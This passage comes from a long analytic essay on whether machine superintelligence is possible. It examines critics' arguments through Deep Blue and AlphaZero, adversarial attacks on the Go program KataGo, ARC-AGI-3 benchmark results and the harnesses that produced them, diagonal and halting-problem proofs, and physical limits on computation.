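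A general factor also describes differences between the people or machines in a sample, on the particular tests they took. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls *g* a misnomer because it shows that human abilities are correlated, not that humans are intelligent in every domain. Pinker draws the same distinction in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, where he calls the concept of general intelligence "meaningless" but says that he doesn't mean *g*. Likewise, the language models' general factor gives no information about their ability to wash dishes, since none of the tests measured it.

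Whether engineers can raise many abilities at once matters more for superintelligence than whether there is one general ability. The results for language models suggest that they can, to some extent. Developers who train a larger model on more data usually get better scores in law, programming and translation without working on each separately. Whatever the cause, this is at least a general method of improvement. It has worked over the range of models built so far, but we can't tell from the correlations between scores how much further it will go.

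If this method continues to work, machines could overtake people in many domains within a short time. Otherwise, developers may have to proceed one domain at a time, as Pinker expects, and reaching virtually all of them would take much longer.

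## What success at chess, Go and other special tasks shows

Pinker sees a win at Go as progress at Go and little else. A. Keller uses the same idea against Bostrom in *Artificial, But Not Intelligent*, published by Against Professional Philosophy. He writes that AI systems do well at special tasks because they are algorithms and those tasks have a "special regularity" to exploit. A regularity is any pattern that lets a program do better than guessing. Keller also holds that superintelligence presupposes boundless intelligence, and concludes that it is "in all probability impossible".

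In steps, the companion argument runs:

1. A program beats people at a task by exploiting the regularities of that task.
2. Most other tasks lack those regularities.
3. So the win is not evidence of a general capacity.
4. So better programs of this kind will never add up to a general capacity.

The first three steps describe the early chess programs well. The fourth is a prediction, and it needs support of its own.

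### How Deep Blue chose a move

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Its basic method was game-tree search, which works like this:

1. List every legal move, every reply to each move, every answer to each reply, and so on to some depth.
2. Give each final position a score, with higher scores for positions that favour White.
3. Work backwards. Where it is Black's turn, assume that Black picks the lowest score. Where it is White's turn, assume that White picks the highest.
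4. Play the move that comes out best.

A very simple program can play decent chess. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* describes one that its writer built with two other students in 2001, which checkmated their professor. It looked four moves ahead and scored positions by counting pieces, with nine points for a queen and five for a rook.

Suppose White is choosing between moves A and B, and Black has three replies to each:

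| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | −5, +1, +9 | −5 |
| B | 0, +1, +2 | 0 |

White plays B. Move A would win a queen if Black blundered, but the program assumes that Black will find the reply worth −5.

The program can also skip much of the work. If it looks at B first and finds that B is worth 0, it can abandon A as soon as it sees the reply worth −5, because the other replies can't make A better than B. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so looking four moves ahead means about 1.5 million final positions. If the program examines moves in the best possible order, it can choose the same move as a full search after scoring only 2,449 of those positions.

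Deep Blue did this on a very large scale. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described it in *Deep Blue* (2002). The machine had 480 chips made for chess and searched an average of 126 million positions per second during the match. It scored positions using about 8,000 features, such as king safety, and searched forcing lines much more deeply than others. Grandmasters prepared its openings, and it could look up the correct result of endgames with five or fewer pieces.

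Little of Deep Blue's design is useful outside chess. The search works because both players see the whole board and the rules are complete, so the program can calculate exactly what a move will do without playing it. The 8,000 features describe chess positions and the chips could generate only chess moves, so IBM would have had to start again to make Deep Blue translate a letter.

Understanding AI argues that most important tasks are unlike chess in this way. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb, and searching through imagined moves could not have replaced those trials. Bostrom answered in an interview that a more intelligent designer could choose designs that work even when some measurements are uncertain, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. This would reduce the number of experiments, though Bostrom did not estimate by how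 much. Understanding AI accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, but disputes that one system will do so fast enough to take over the world.

### Bostrom's concession, and human chess players

Bostrom had accepted the point about chess in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that engineers could build "a perfectly fine chess engine around a special-purpose algorithm", although playing chess well might have seemed to need abstract concepts and flexible plans. By contrast, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

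Unlike the critics, Bostrom was tempted to speculate from the success at chess that general reasoning might also depend on a surprisingly simple algorithm. Chess is weak evidence for this, because the simple algorithm relied on features of the game that general reasoning lacks.

People exploit the regularities of chess too. In *Perception in Chess*, William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. In positions from real games, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared, because his memory depended on patterns that occur in chess.

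We know the master had general intelligence because he could also learn a language or run a shop. Winning by using a task's regularities therefore doesn't show whether a player has general intelligence.

### What changed with AlphaZero

Deep Blue's knowledge of chess came from people. In 2018 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated how promising each move in a position was and who would win. Before each move, AlphaZero searched ahead, guided by these estimates. After each game, training adjusted the network so that its estimates came closer to the moves the search had preferred and to the actual result. Better estimates led to better searches, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

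In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It searched about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish searched 60 million. AlphaZero used a learning method in place of most of the hand-made chess knowledge in Deep Blue, and the same method worked for three different games.

The players AlphaZero produced were still narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network couldn't play Go. AlphaZero also had the exact rules, so it could compute where any sequence of moves led and easily play as many games as it needed. It played about 44 million games of chess in training. Chollet distinguishes skill from the efficiency of acquiring it, and on his view that is a great deal of experience for one skill.

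DeepMind removed part of this help in MuZero (2020), which learned to predict the consequences of its own moves. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and learned 57 Atari video games, though again with a separate network for each. The companion argument therefore applies to each trained network but less well to the method that trained it. One algorithm was enough for 60 games, which counts against the claim that engineers must invent a new algorithm for every task. Defenders of that claim can fairly reply that all 60 games give clear scores and allow endless practice.

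### How amateurs can beat superhuman Go programs

A program can be better than every human at Go and still have a basic flaw in its play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, a freely available program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is superhuman.

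The attacker won with a trick, not by playing good Go. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a large group in the shape of a ring, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't react until it is too late to save the group. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

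The weakness has been hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against three defended programs:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers trained it on positions from the attack | 91% |
| The researchers alternated many rounds of attack and defence | 81% |
| The researchers used a different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

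The defences often stopped the attacks that the programs had already met. The new attackers mostly found other versions of the ring trick.

These results support the companion argument. A person who has learned when a group is surrounded can apply the idea to a ring as easily as to any other shape. KataGo seems to have learned patterns that were reliable in the games it played against itself, where such rings were rare. We can't run quite the same experiment on people, because nobody can play millions of games against a person who never learns from losing. Most players who lost a ring this way would be more careful in the next game, which is another difference between people and KataGo.

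KataGo still beats professionals who play normally, but the attacks show that a program can be superhuman on average and still fail in ways a beginner would avoid. Even a very high score at one task is therefore poor evidence of understanding, let alone of a general capacity.

### Landgrebe and Smith on what can be modelled

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith defend a much stronger claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, whose second edition appeared in 2025. They think machines succeed only where people can describe a system mathematically well enough for a computer to work with the description. Chess is such a system. The human brain, they argue, is not. Their argument against machines that equal human intelligence has two main premises:

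1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and the rest of the central nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them operate inside a computer.

They use "complex system" to mean roughly one that keeps changing its own parts and rules of interaction, takes in energy from outside, and behaves differently in different surroundings. Past data from such a system may not represent its future, so a program that learns from the data will eventually go wrong. This is a reasonable description of economies and conversations, and it explains why no program is as good at politics as chess engines are at chess.

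The argument also assumes that a machine can equal human intelligence only by modelling the system that produces it, and this assumption is easier to doubt. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, and a machine can match a performance without copying its cause. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how each one folds. Evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of it.

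Landgrebe and Smith could reply that some performances are themselves too complex for a machine to match. They argued in a 2019 paper that no machine could master human dialogue in its full generality, and that machine learning would not change this. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen report on a version of Turing's imitation game in which judges chatted with a person and a machine for five minutes and then had to pick the person. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a human character.

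Five minutes of chat covers much less than dialogue in its full generality, so this doesn't refute the 2019 claim, but it shows that a program can handle a good deal of open-ended conversation even though no one has an equation for it. Landgrebe and Smith's second premise may be true of exact models, but the machines that have surprised people in recent years use approximate models.

### The diagonal proof

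Keller tries to support the fourth step of the companion argument with a proof. If the proof worked, it would apply to every possible learning algorithm. The underlying mathematics is standard, and he credits Kurt Ammon with the idea of applying it to AI.

The proof concerns total computable functions. Such a function takes any of the numbers 0, 1, 2, … and returns one of these numbers, and some program calculates it and always stops with an answer. Doubling a number is an example. The question is whether one program could list programs for all of these functions.

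Suppose that it could, and call the programs on its list *P*₀, *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on. The list might begin like this:

| Program | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P*₀: always 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *P*₁: *n* | 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| *P*₂: *n*² | 0 | 1 | **4** | 9 |
| *P*₃: 2^*n* | 1 | 2 | 4 | **8** |

Now define a new function by adding 1 to each number on the diagonal:

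*f*(*n*) = *Pₙ*(*n*) + 1

Here *f* begins 1, 2, 5, 9. It is computable, because we can find the program *Pₙ* on the list, run it on *n* and add 1. It is total, because every program on the list always stops. So *f* should be on the list, say as *Pₘ*. But then *Pₘ*(*m*) = *f*(*m*) = *Pₘ*(*m*) + 1, which would make 0 equal to 1. So no program can list all the total computable functions.

Keller then treats a learning algorithm as a program that makes such a list. We can number every possible set of training data, and the learner turns each set into a trained program. If those programs always stop, the proof applies and there is some *f* that the learner will never produce, whatever data we give it. Another learner might produce *f* but will miss something else. Keller concludes that every learner has blind spots and none can be general.

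The proof is correct, but it covers only learners whose trained programs always stop. A system that writes code in an ordinary programming language can write any program, including some that run forever, so the proof does not apply to it. But Mark Gold proved in 1967 that even a computable learner that can write any program will fail on some total computable function. Shown that function's values one at a time, the learner never settles on a correct program.

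The learner's failure to learn *f* may matter very little. A trained program counts as missing *f* if it gets even one input wrong, so it could be right about every other number. *f* is also a strange function to want to learn, because to find *f*(1,000) we would have to train the learner on data set number 1,000, run the resulting program on the number 1,000, and add 1. Keller defines general intelligence as the ability to discover arbitrary computable regularities in arbitrary data. As with the No Free Lunch theorem, a mind could fail that standard and still be better than us at everything we care about.

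### Whether the proof separates machines from people

Keller thinks the proof does not apply to people. He points out that no general algorithm exists for doing mathematics or writing programs, yet people do both, and he takes this as a sign that human abilities exceed those of algorithms.

This doesn't follow, because "no general algorithm" means that no single program solves every case, and people don't solve every case either. For example, suppose a program checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. No one knows whether it ever stops, because that depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to settle since 1742. Programs can also solve many individual cases of problems that no program solves in general. To show that people go beyond algorithms, Keller would need a task that people can do in every case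 and no program can.

If a computer could in principle simulate a person's learning, we could use the method that produced *f* to build a function that the person would never learn. If no computer could do this, the proof wouldn't apply to people, but someone would first have to show that no computer could. Keller cites work on physical systems with properties that can't always be computed, including a 2015 proof that no algorithm can always decide whether a material has a gap above its lowest energy level. The 2015 proof concerns idealised materials of infinite size, and doesn't show that brains do anything uncomputable.

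Keller accepts that engineers could build an artificial general intelligence, perhaps quite simply, by letting a physical process outside the program's control trigger changes to the program, which he compares to mutation. But earlier he counts a learner's random steps as part of its input, so that the proof still applies. We could count the outside triggers as input too. Only finitely many would occur in any finite time, and the new system would have blind spots like the old one.

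He gives two reasons why such a machine wouldn't become superintelligent. It would make mistakes, because nothing can guarantee that a creative step beyond the known rules is correct. It would also be slow, because no known pattern narrows the search for new ideas. Both reasons are plausible, but they also apply to people. Against Professional Philosophy gives no reason why a machine that creates by trial and error couldn't run its trials a thousand times faster than people do, at least when the trials can be run inside a computer.

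### Testing the argument on general-purpose models

The best evidence about the fourth step comes from general-purpose models. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is useful here because it takes away the help that Deep Blue and AlphaZero had. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

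The score depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the human baseline. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than the baseline. People can solve every game, but an ordinary person would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

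The best models scored about 0.5% in March. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a record of 30.16% in July, on an unpublished set of games. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on that set, depending on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them. Astra's scores at different settings for reasoning effort were:

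| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The harness made a large difference, but it didn't supply any knowledge of the games, so it can't account for all of the performance.

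It mostly supplied memory. OpenAI had looked into the problem in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the test, and found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn. A person who forgot every thought after each move, apart from a few notes, would also play badly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's later results fit it.

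Sol's result also suggests that the model matters as much as the memory. With the same two features, Sol reached 38.3% and Astra reached 99.9%, though the comparison is rough because Sol played the public games and Astra the unpublished ones. Astra's Standard score shows that it does much worse when it has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

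Other harnesses give the model more help. Zeng and colleagues had existing models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. Without any change to the models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of two Claude models scored about 99%. ARC Prize has not verified these scores, and the researchers reran the games with low scores and kept the better result. People supplied the strategy, which is well suited to games with exact rules, so some of the credit belongs to them. Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, told The Decoder that it is acceptable for companies to test with different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

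In a further experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. Each program was as narrow as Deep Blue, but Astra wrote them itself, for a game whose rules it had just worked out. In the companion argument, special-purpose algorithms are the opposite of a general capacity, but here the model's more general ability was partly an ability to write them.

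### What the ARC-AGI-3 results leave open

A defender of the companion argument can say that the games have regularities of their own. ARC Prize acknowledges this, saying that the test has a "tightly bounded scope and format", with fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but that baseline is the median number of actions taken by ordinary people who finished the level, not the number taken by the best human player.

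A narrow system can also do well on a test of general reasoning. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, which its developers designed around the layout of ARC puzzles and trained only on those puzzles. After a little over four hours of training and testing on one chip, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in the first version of the test. On the second version it solved only about 17%. So a high score on a test made to measure a general capacity doesn't establish that a system has it, and we have to know what else the system can do.

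General-purpose models can do many jobs that a chess engine can't. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, describes trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on several very different jobs. When he asked it to turn a tiny keyboard into a game console, it used the code of two existing apps to work out how to control the keys, then wrote six games. When he told it to start a business, it compared 22 ideas, then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sellers. These are one user's impressions. Mollick calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, and he says "almost" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

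Success at a task is stronger evidence of a general capacity when a special-purpose system would have been less likely to achieve it. Engineers built Deep Blue to win at chess, so its victory was about as likely without a general capacity as with one, and is almost no evidence of one. Suppose that a special-purpose system has a one in ten chance of doing well at a task nobody prepared it for. Its chance of doing well at five unrelated tasks of that kind would be one in 100,000. This calculation overstates the evidence from today's models, since their training data covers so much that few tasks are wholly new to them. Even so, their broad success is hard to explain without some general capacity.

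For the same reason, Deep Blue's victory doesn't show that a general capacity is impossible. If engineers can win at chess without building one, their win isn't evidence about whether they could build one by other means. So although Keller and Pinker are right that nobody should have predicted superintelligence from chess, they can't use chess to rule it out.

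## Limits set by physics, logic and computation

Kelly's comparison with temperature only weakly supports the premise that intelligence cannot increase without bound, but physics and mathematics support it much more strongly. A thinking machine is a physical device that computes, and there are known limits on what any such device can do with a given amount of energy, matter or time. Most of these limits apply to human brains too. A limit could rule out superintelligence only if it were close to what people can already do, or if it restricted machines more than people.

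### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer that erases one bit of information must release at least this much energy as heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

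The laws of physics never turn two different states of the world into exactly the same state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the surroundings must end up different in the two cases. That difference is in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

Some operations avoid this energy loss because they erase no information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so we can always work out the input from the output. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the operation loses information. The physicist Seth Lloyd notes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to do any computation using only operations that lose no information. But in practice every computer makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits.

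To see how close the brain is to Landauer's limit, we need an estimate of how much it computes. J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, thought that well-designed software might need only 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second to match a person. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith reviewed many estimates and concluded that 10^15 arithmetic operations per second were more likely than not to be enough. Estimates based on counting neurons and their connections mostly fell between 10^13 and 10^17.

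We also need to know how many bits a computer erases in each arithmetic operation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit answer loses eight bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. That gives a limit of about 3 × 10^19 arithmetic operations per joule. The brain runs on 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so the comparison is:

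| Estimate of the brain's operations per second | Operations per joule | How many times higher the limit is |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 60,000,000 |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 600,000 |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 6,000 |

Raye says in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that the evidence increasingly shows human brains converging on physical limits, but he gives no figures. He would be right about energy if the brain did far more computation than these estimates suggest. Carlsmith thought a requirement as high as 10^21 operations per second was unlikely but could not rule it out, and at that level the brain would be at Landauer's limit. Real devices also spend energy moving signals and guarding against errors, so machines can do less computation per unit of energy in practice than the theoretical limit allows.

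Landauer's limit restricts how many bits a machine can erase per joule, but it doesn't restrict how many joules the machine can use. A data centre that draws 100 million watts uses as much power as five million human brains. Even if no machine could be more efficient than a brain, engineers could still build one that did five million times as much computing.

### Operations per kilogram

In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* that the mass of any system, living or man-made, limits how fast it can process data. He arrived at the limit by combining Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Bremermann's Limit* gives it as 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram, including the mass of the system's power supply.

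Lloyd notes that other physicists criticised Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty principle. His own derivation uses a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. To flip a bit, a computer has to move from one physical state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. A system with average energy *E* needs at least this long to do so:

*t* = π*ħ* / 2*E*

A system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/(π*ħ*) operations per second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^(−34) joule-seconds. If we convert a kilogram of matter entirely into energy, *E* is about 9 × 10^16 joules, and the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise the limit, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

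Lloyd calls this imaginary machine the "ultimate laptop", and he doesn't expect anyone to build it. Its memory would look like a small piece of the Big Bang, at more than half a billion degrees. Removing errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output. He also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter in which each atomic nucleus stores one bit. It would hold about 10^25 bits, and the natural forces between nuclei and electrons could change each bit about 10^15 times per second, or about 10^40 operations per second in total.

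These are logical operations on single bits, and one arithmetic operation may take hundreds of them. If we assume it takes a thousand, the brain's 10^15 arithmetic operations per second correspond to 10^18 logical ones. A kilogram of ordinary matter could then perform 10^22 times as many operations per second as a brain.

Later calculations haven't changed this conclusion much. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts the limits for the ultimate laptop a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for parallel computing and a billion times lower for serial computing. Even the lower limit is more than 10^23 times our estimate for the brain.

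Lloyd calculates in a second paper, *Computational capacity of the universe*, that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits so far. This rules out infinite computation in the past, but the future is harder to settle. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that a civilisation could think forever on a finite store of energy if the universe kept cooling. If the civilisation spends half of its remaining energy in each period, and the temperature also halves, then by Landauer's formula each bit takes half as much energy to erase as in the period before. The civilisation can therefore erase the same number of bits in every period without ever running out of energy.

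Astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If the acceleration continues, the universe will cool towards a minimum temperature above absolute zero, and Dyson's scheme will eventually fail. Physics therefore probably supports the critics' second premise, but the limit on computation is enormously higher than what the brain performs.

### Signals and the size of a mind

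In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that a neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles per second, ten million times as many. *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024) lists his other comparisons, including that engineers can keep adding parts to a computer and that its working memory can hold far more than the five or so items a person can keep in mind.

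The ratio of ten million shows that the brain's parts are slow compared with what physics allows, but not that a machine would think ten million times as fast. A processor needs many cycles to imitate one neuron combining signals from thousands of others, and the brain's 86 billion neurons all work at once.

Slow signals also limit the size of a brain. Suppose any two parts of a mind must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres per second, so a biological brain could be at most 60 centimetres across. A machine whose signals moved at the speed of light could be 1,500 kilometres across. Bostrom's similar calculation gives a machine the size of a dwarf planet.

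The speed of light limits how closely the parts of a very large, very fast mind can work together. A signal traveling at light speed takes about 42 milliseconds to cover a distance equal to the Earth's diameter. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, that delay would feel like 42 seconds, and to one running a million times faster, almost twelve hours. Distant parts of such a mind would have to work more independently than the two halves of a brain do, with long waits between messages.

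The speed of light limits how far a single mind could grow. This limit applies to machines more than to us, because no brain is large enough for it to matter. But it leaves machines plenty of room to grow. A signal could cross a machine one metre wide in about three billionths of a second, and many such machines could form what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence.

### How much room current AI has

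Current computers are very far from these limits. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates how much further AI could advance before reaching physical limits. It measures this in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase | Main reasoning |
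|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 | Developers could make AI learn as efficiently as people, then more efficiently |
| Chip technology | 10^6 | Today's chips do about 10^13 operations per joule, and Landauer's limit is about 3 × 10^19 |
| Chip production on Earth | 10^5 | AI could use a hundred times its current share of electricity, and solar power could increase the supply 3,000-fold |
| Chip production in space | a further 10^9 | Solar panels could capture the Sun's whole output |

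Multiplying the first three gives a 10^23-fold increase, and including space gives a 10^32-fold increase. The researchers call their work a rough note and say they are less confident in it than usual. They leave out human obstacles such as regulation, and they say progress could slow long before it reached physical limits.

The software figure is the least certain. It rests on an estimate that a person needs about 10^24 operations for a lifetime of learning, and a forecast that OpenAI would use about 10^29 to train GPT-6, which did not yet exist. If an operation is equally useful in both, matching human efficiency would be a gain of 10^5. The figure also includes a factor of between 10^4 and 10^10 for learning more efficiently than people do, on the grounds that people spend little of their lives in focused study and that the brain evolved by blind search. Chollet, who thinks people are already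 close to the optimum, would reject most of that factor. Without it, the total increase possible on Earth would be 10^16.

But a machine with 10^16 times as much computation would not necessarily be more intelligent, since it could spend every operation adding 1 to a number. An elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as ours, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching only a thousandth as many positions. We therefore can't infer the upper limit of intelligence from hardware limits, which only remove one reason for thinking it is near the human level. A critic could accept all the numbers above and still argue that extra computation soon stops making much difference, but the evidence would have to come from outside physics.

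### What no program can decide or prove

Some problems have no general solution however much computing power is available. The best known is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Turing's proof that no program can always answer it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a program *H* always gives the right answer for any program and any input.
2. Write a program *D* that takes the text of a program as its input and uses *H* to check whether that program would stop when given its own text.
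3. If *H* answers that it would stop, *D* runs forever. Otherwise *D* stops.
4. Give *D* its own text. If *H* answers that *D* stops, *D* runs forever, and if *H* answers that *D* runs forever, *D* stops. Either way *H* is wrong, so *H* cannot exist.

The logician Kurt Gödel had proved a related limit in 1931. If a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and definite enough for a computer to check proofs from it, then some true statements about numbers have no proof from those axioms. We can see why from the halting problem, which no computer can solve. If such axioms proved only truths and settled whether each program stops, a computer could solve the halting problem by listing all the proofs one by one until it found the answer for a given program.

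These results leave people and machines in much the same position, since people can't settle every mathematical question either. Raye cites a related theorem to argue that a superintelligence reasoning about another one could only simulate it. The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but engineers can often choose programs that are easier to analyse. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof that seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Raye grants that there is "a great deal of room above us".

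The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees that people are in the same position. Gödel showed how to take any suitable set of axioms and write down a true statement that cannot be proved from them. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so their minds must do something no computer can. If he were right, Gödel's theorem would limit machines but not people.

But Gödel's sentence is true only if the axioms are consistent. We may be confident that a simple set of axioms is consistent, but nobody could just see that about axioms that captured everything a mathematician could ever come to believe, which might fill many books. Mathematicians have also believed inconsistent things. In 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in the system that Gottlob Frege had spent years building. And a computer can prove, as we can, that Gödel's sentence is true if the axioms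 are consistent.

### Why powerful predictors must be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg found a limit that bears more directly on intelligence. Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable prediction method behind AIXI, can learn any pattern a computer can produce. Legg asked whether a simple program could do nearly as well.

A predictor here is a program that sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if nobody can tell when that has happened. For every predictor, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. We can produce this sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of its guess.

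One simple predictor guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last digit. The opposite sequence, in which each digit differs from the predictor's guess, starts with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0. It then guesses 0, so the next digit is 1. A child could continue the resulting pattern of 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

A program can produce a sequence that defeats a given predictor by running the predictor and reversing each guess. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence produced by a program of up to *n* bits must therefore be at least about *n* bits long. Legg also proved that a predictor only slightly longer than that is enough.

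The theorem counts against a short master algorithm, but it places no particular upper limit on intelligence, because engineers can make programs longer. A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, about one long sentence of text, while a model with a hundred billion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 trillion bits. If the brain is a computable predictor, the theorem applies to it too. The human genome, which contains the instructions for growing a brain, is only about six billion bits long.

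Legg also showed that, within any given set of axioms, there is a level of complexity above which nobody can prove that a predictor can learn every sequence up to that complexity, even if it can. He puts this level at around a thousand bits for reasonable choices of axioms. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly a matter of experiment. Companies already develop AI largely by experiment, and evolution produced intelligence without proofs.

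The sequences that require complex predictors are also unusual in how long they take to compute. If some program can produce each digit of a sequence in fewer than 2^*n* steps, where *n* is the position of the digit, one short predictor can in theory learn the sequence. The predictor tries every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each. To predict the digit after the hundredth, it would need up to about 6 × 10^60 steps, so no machine will ever solve the problem this way in practice.

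### What a thousandfold faster machine gains

Suppose we have *n* switches, each of which can be on or off, and want a setting that satisfies a list of conditions. There are 2^*n* settings, so every extra switch doubles the number to check. Many practical problems have this form, including many in scheduling, planning and circuit design.

The table below gives the size *n* of the largest problem a machine could finish in an hour if the problem needed *n*² or 2^*n* steps. The last row uses Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter.

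| Steps per second | Largest *n* if the problem takes *n*² steps | Largest *n* if the problem takes 2^*n* steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 1.9 million | 41 |
| 10^12 | 60 million | 51 |
| 10^40 | 6 × 10^21 | 144 |

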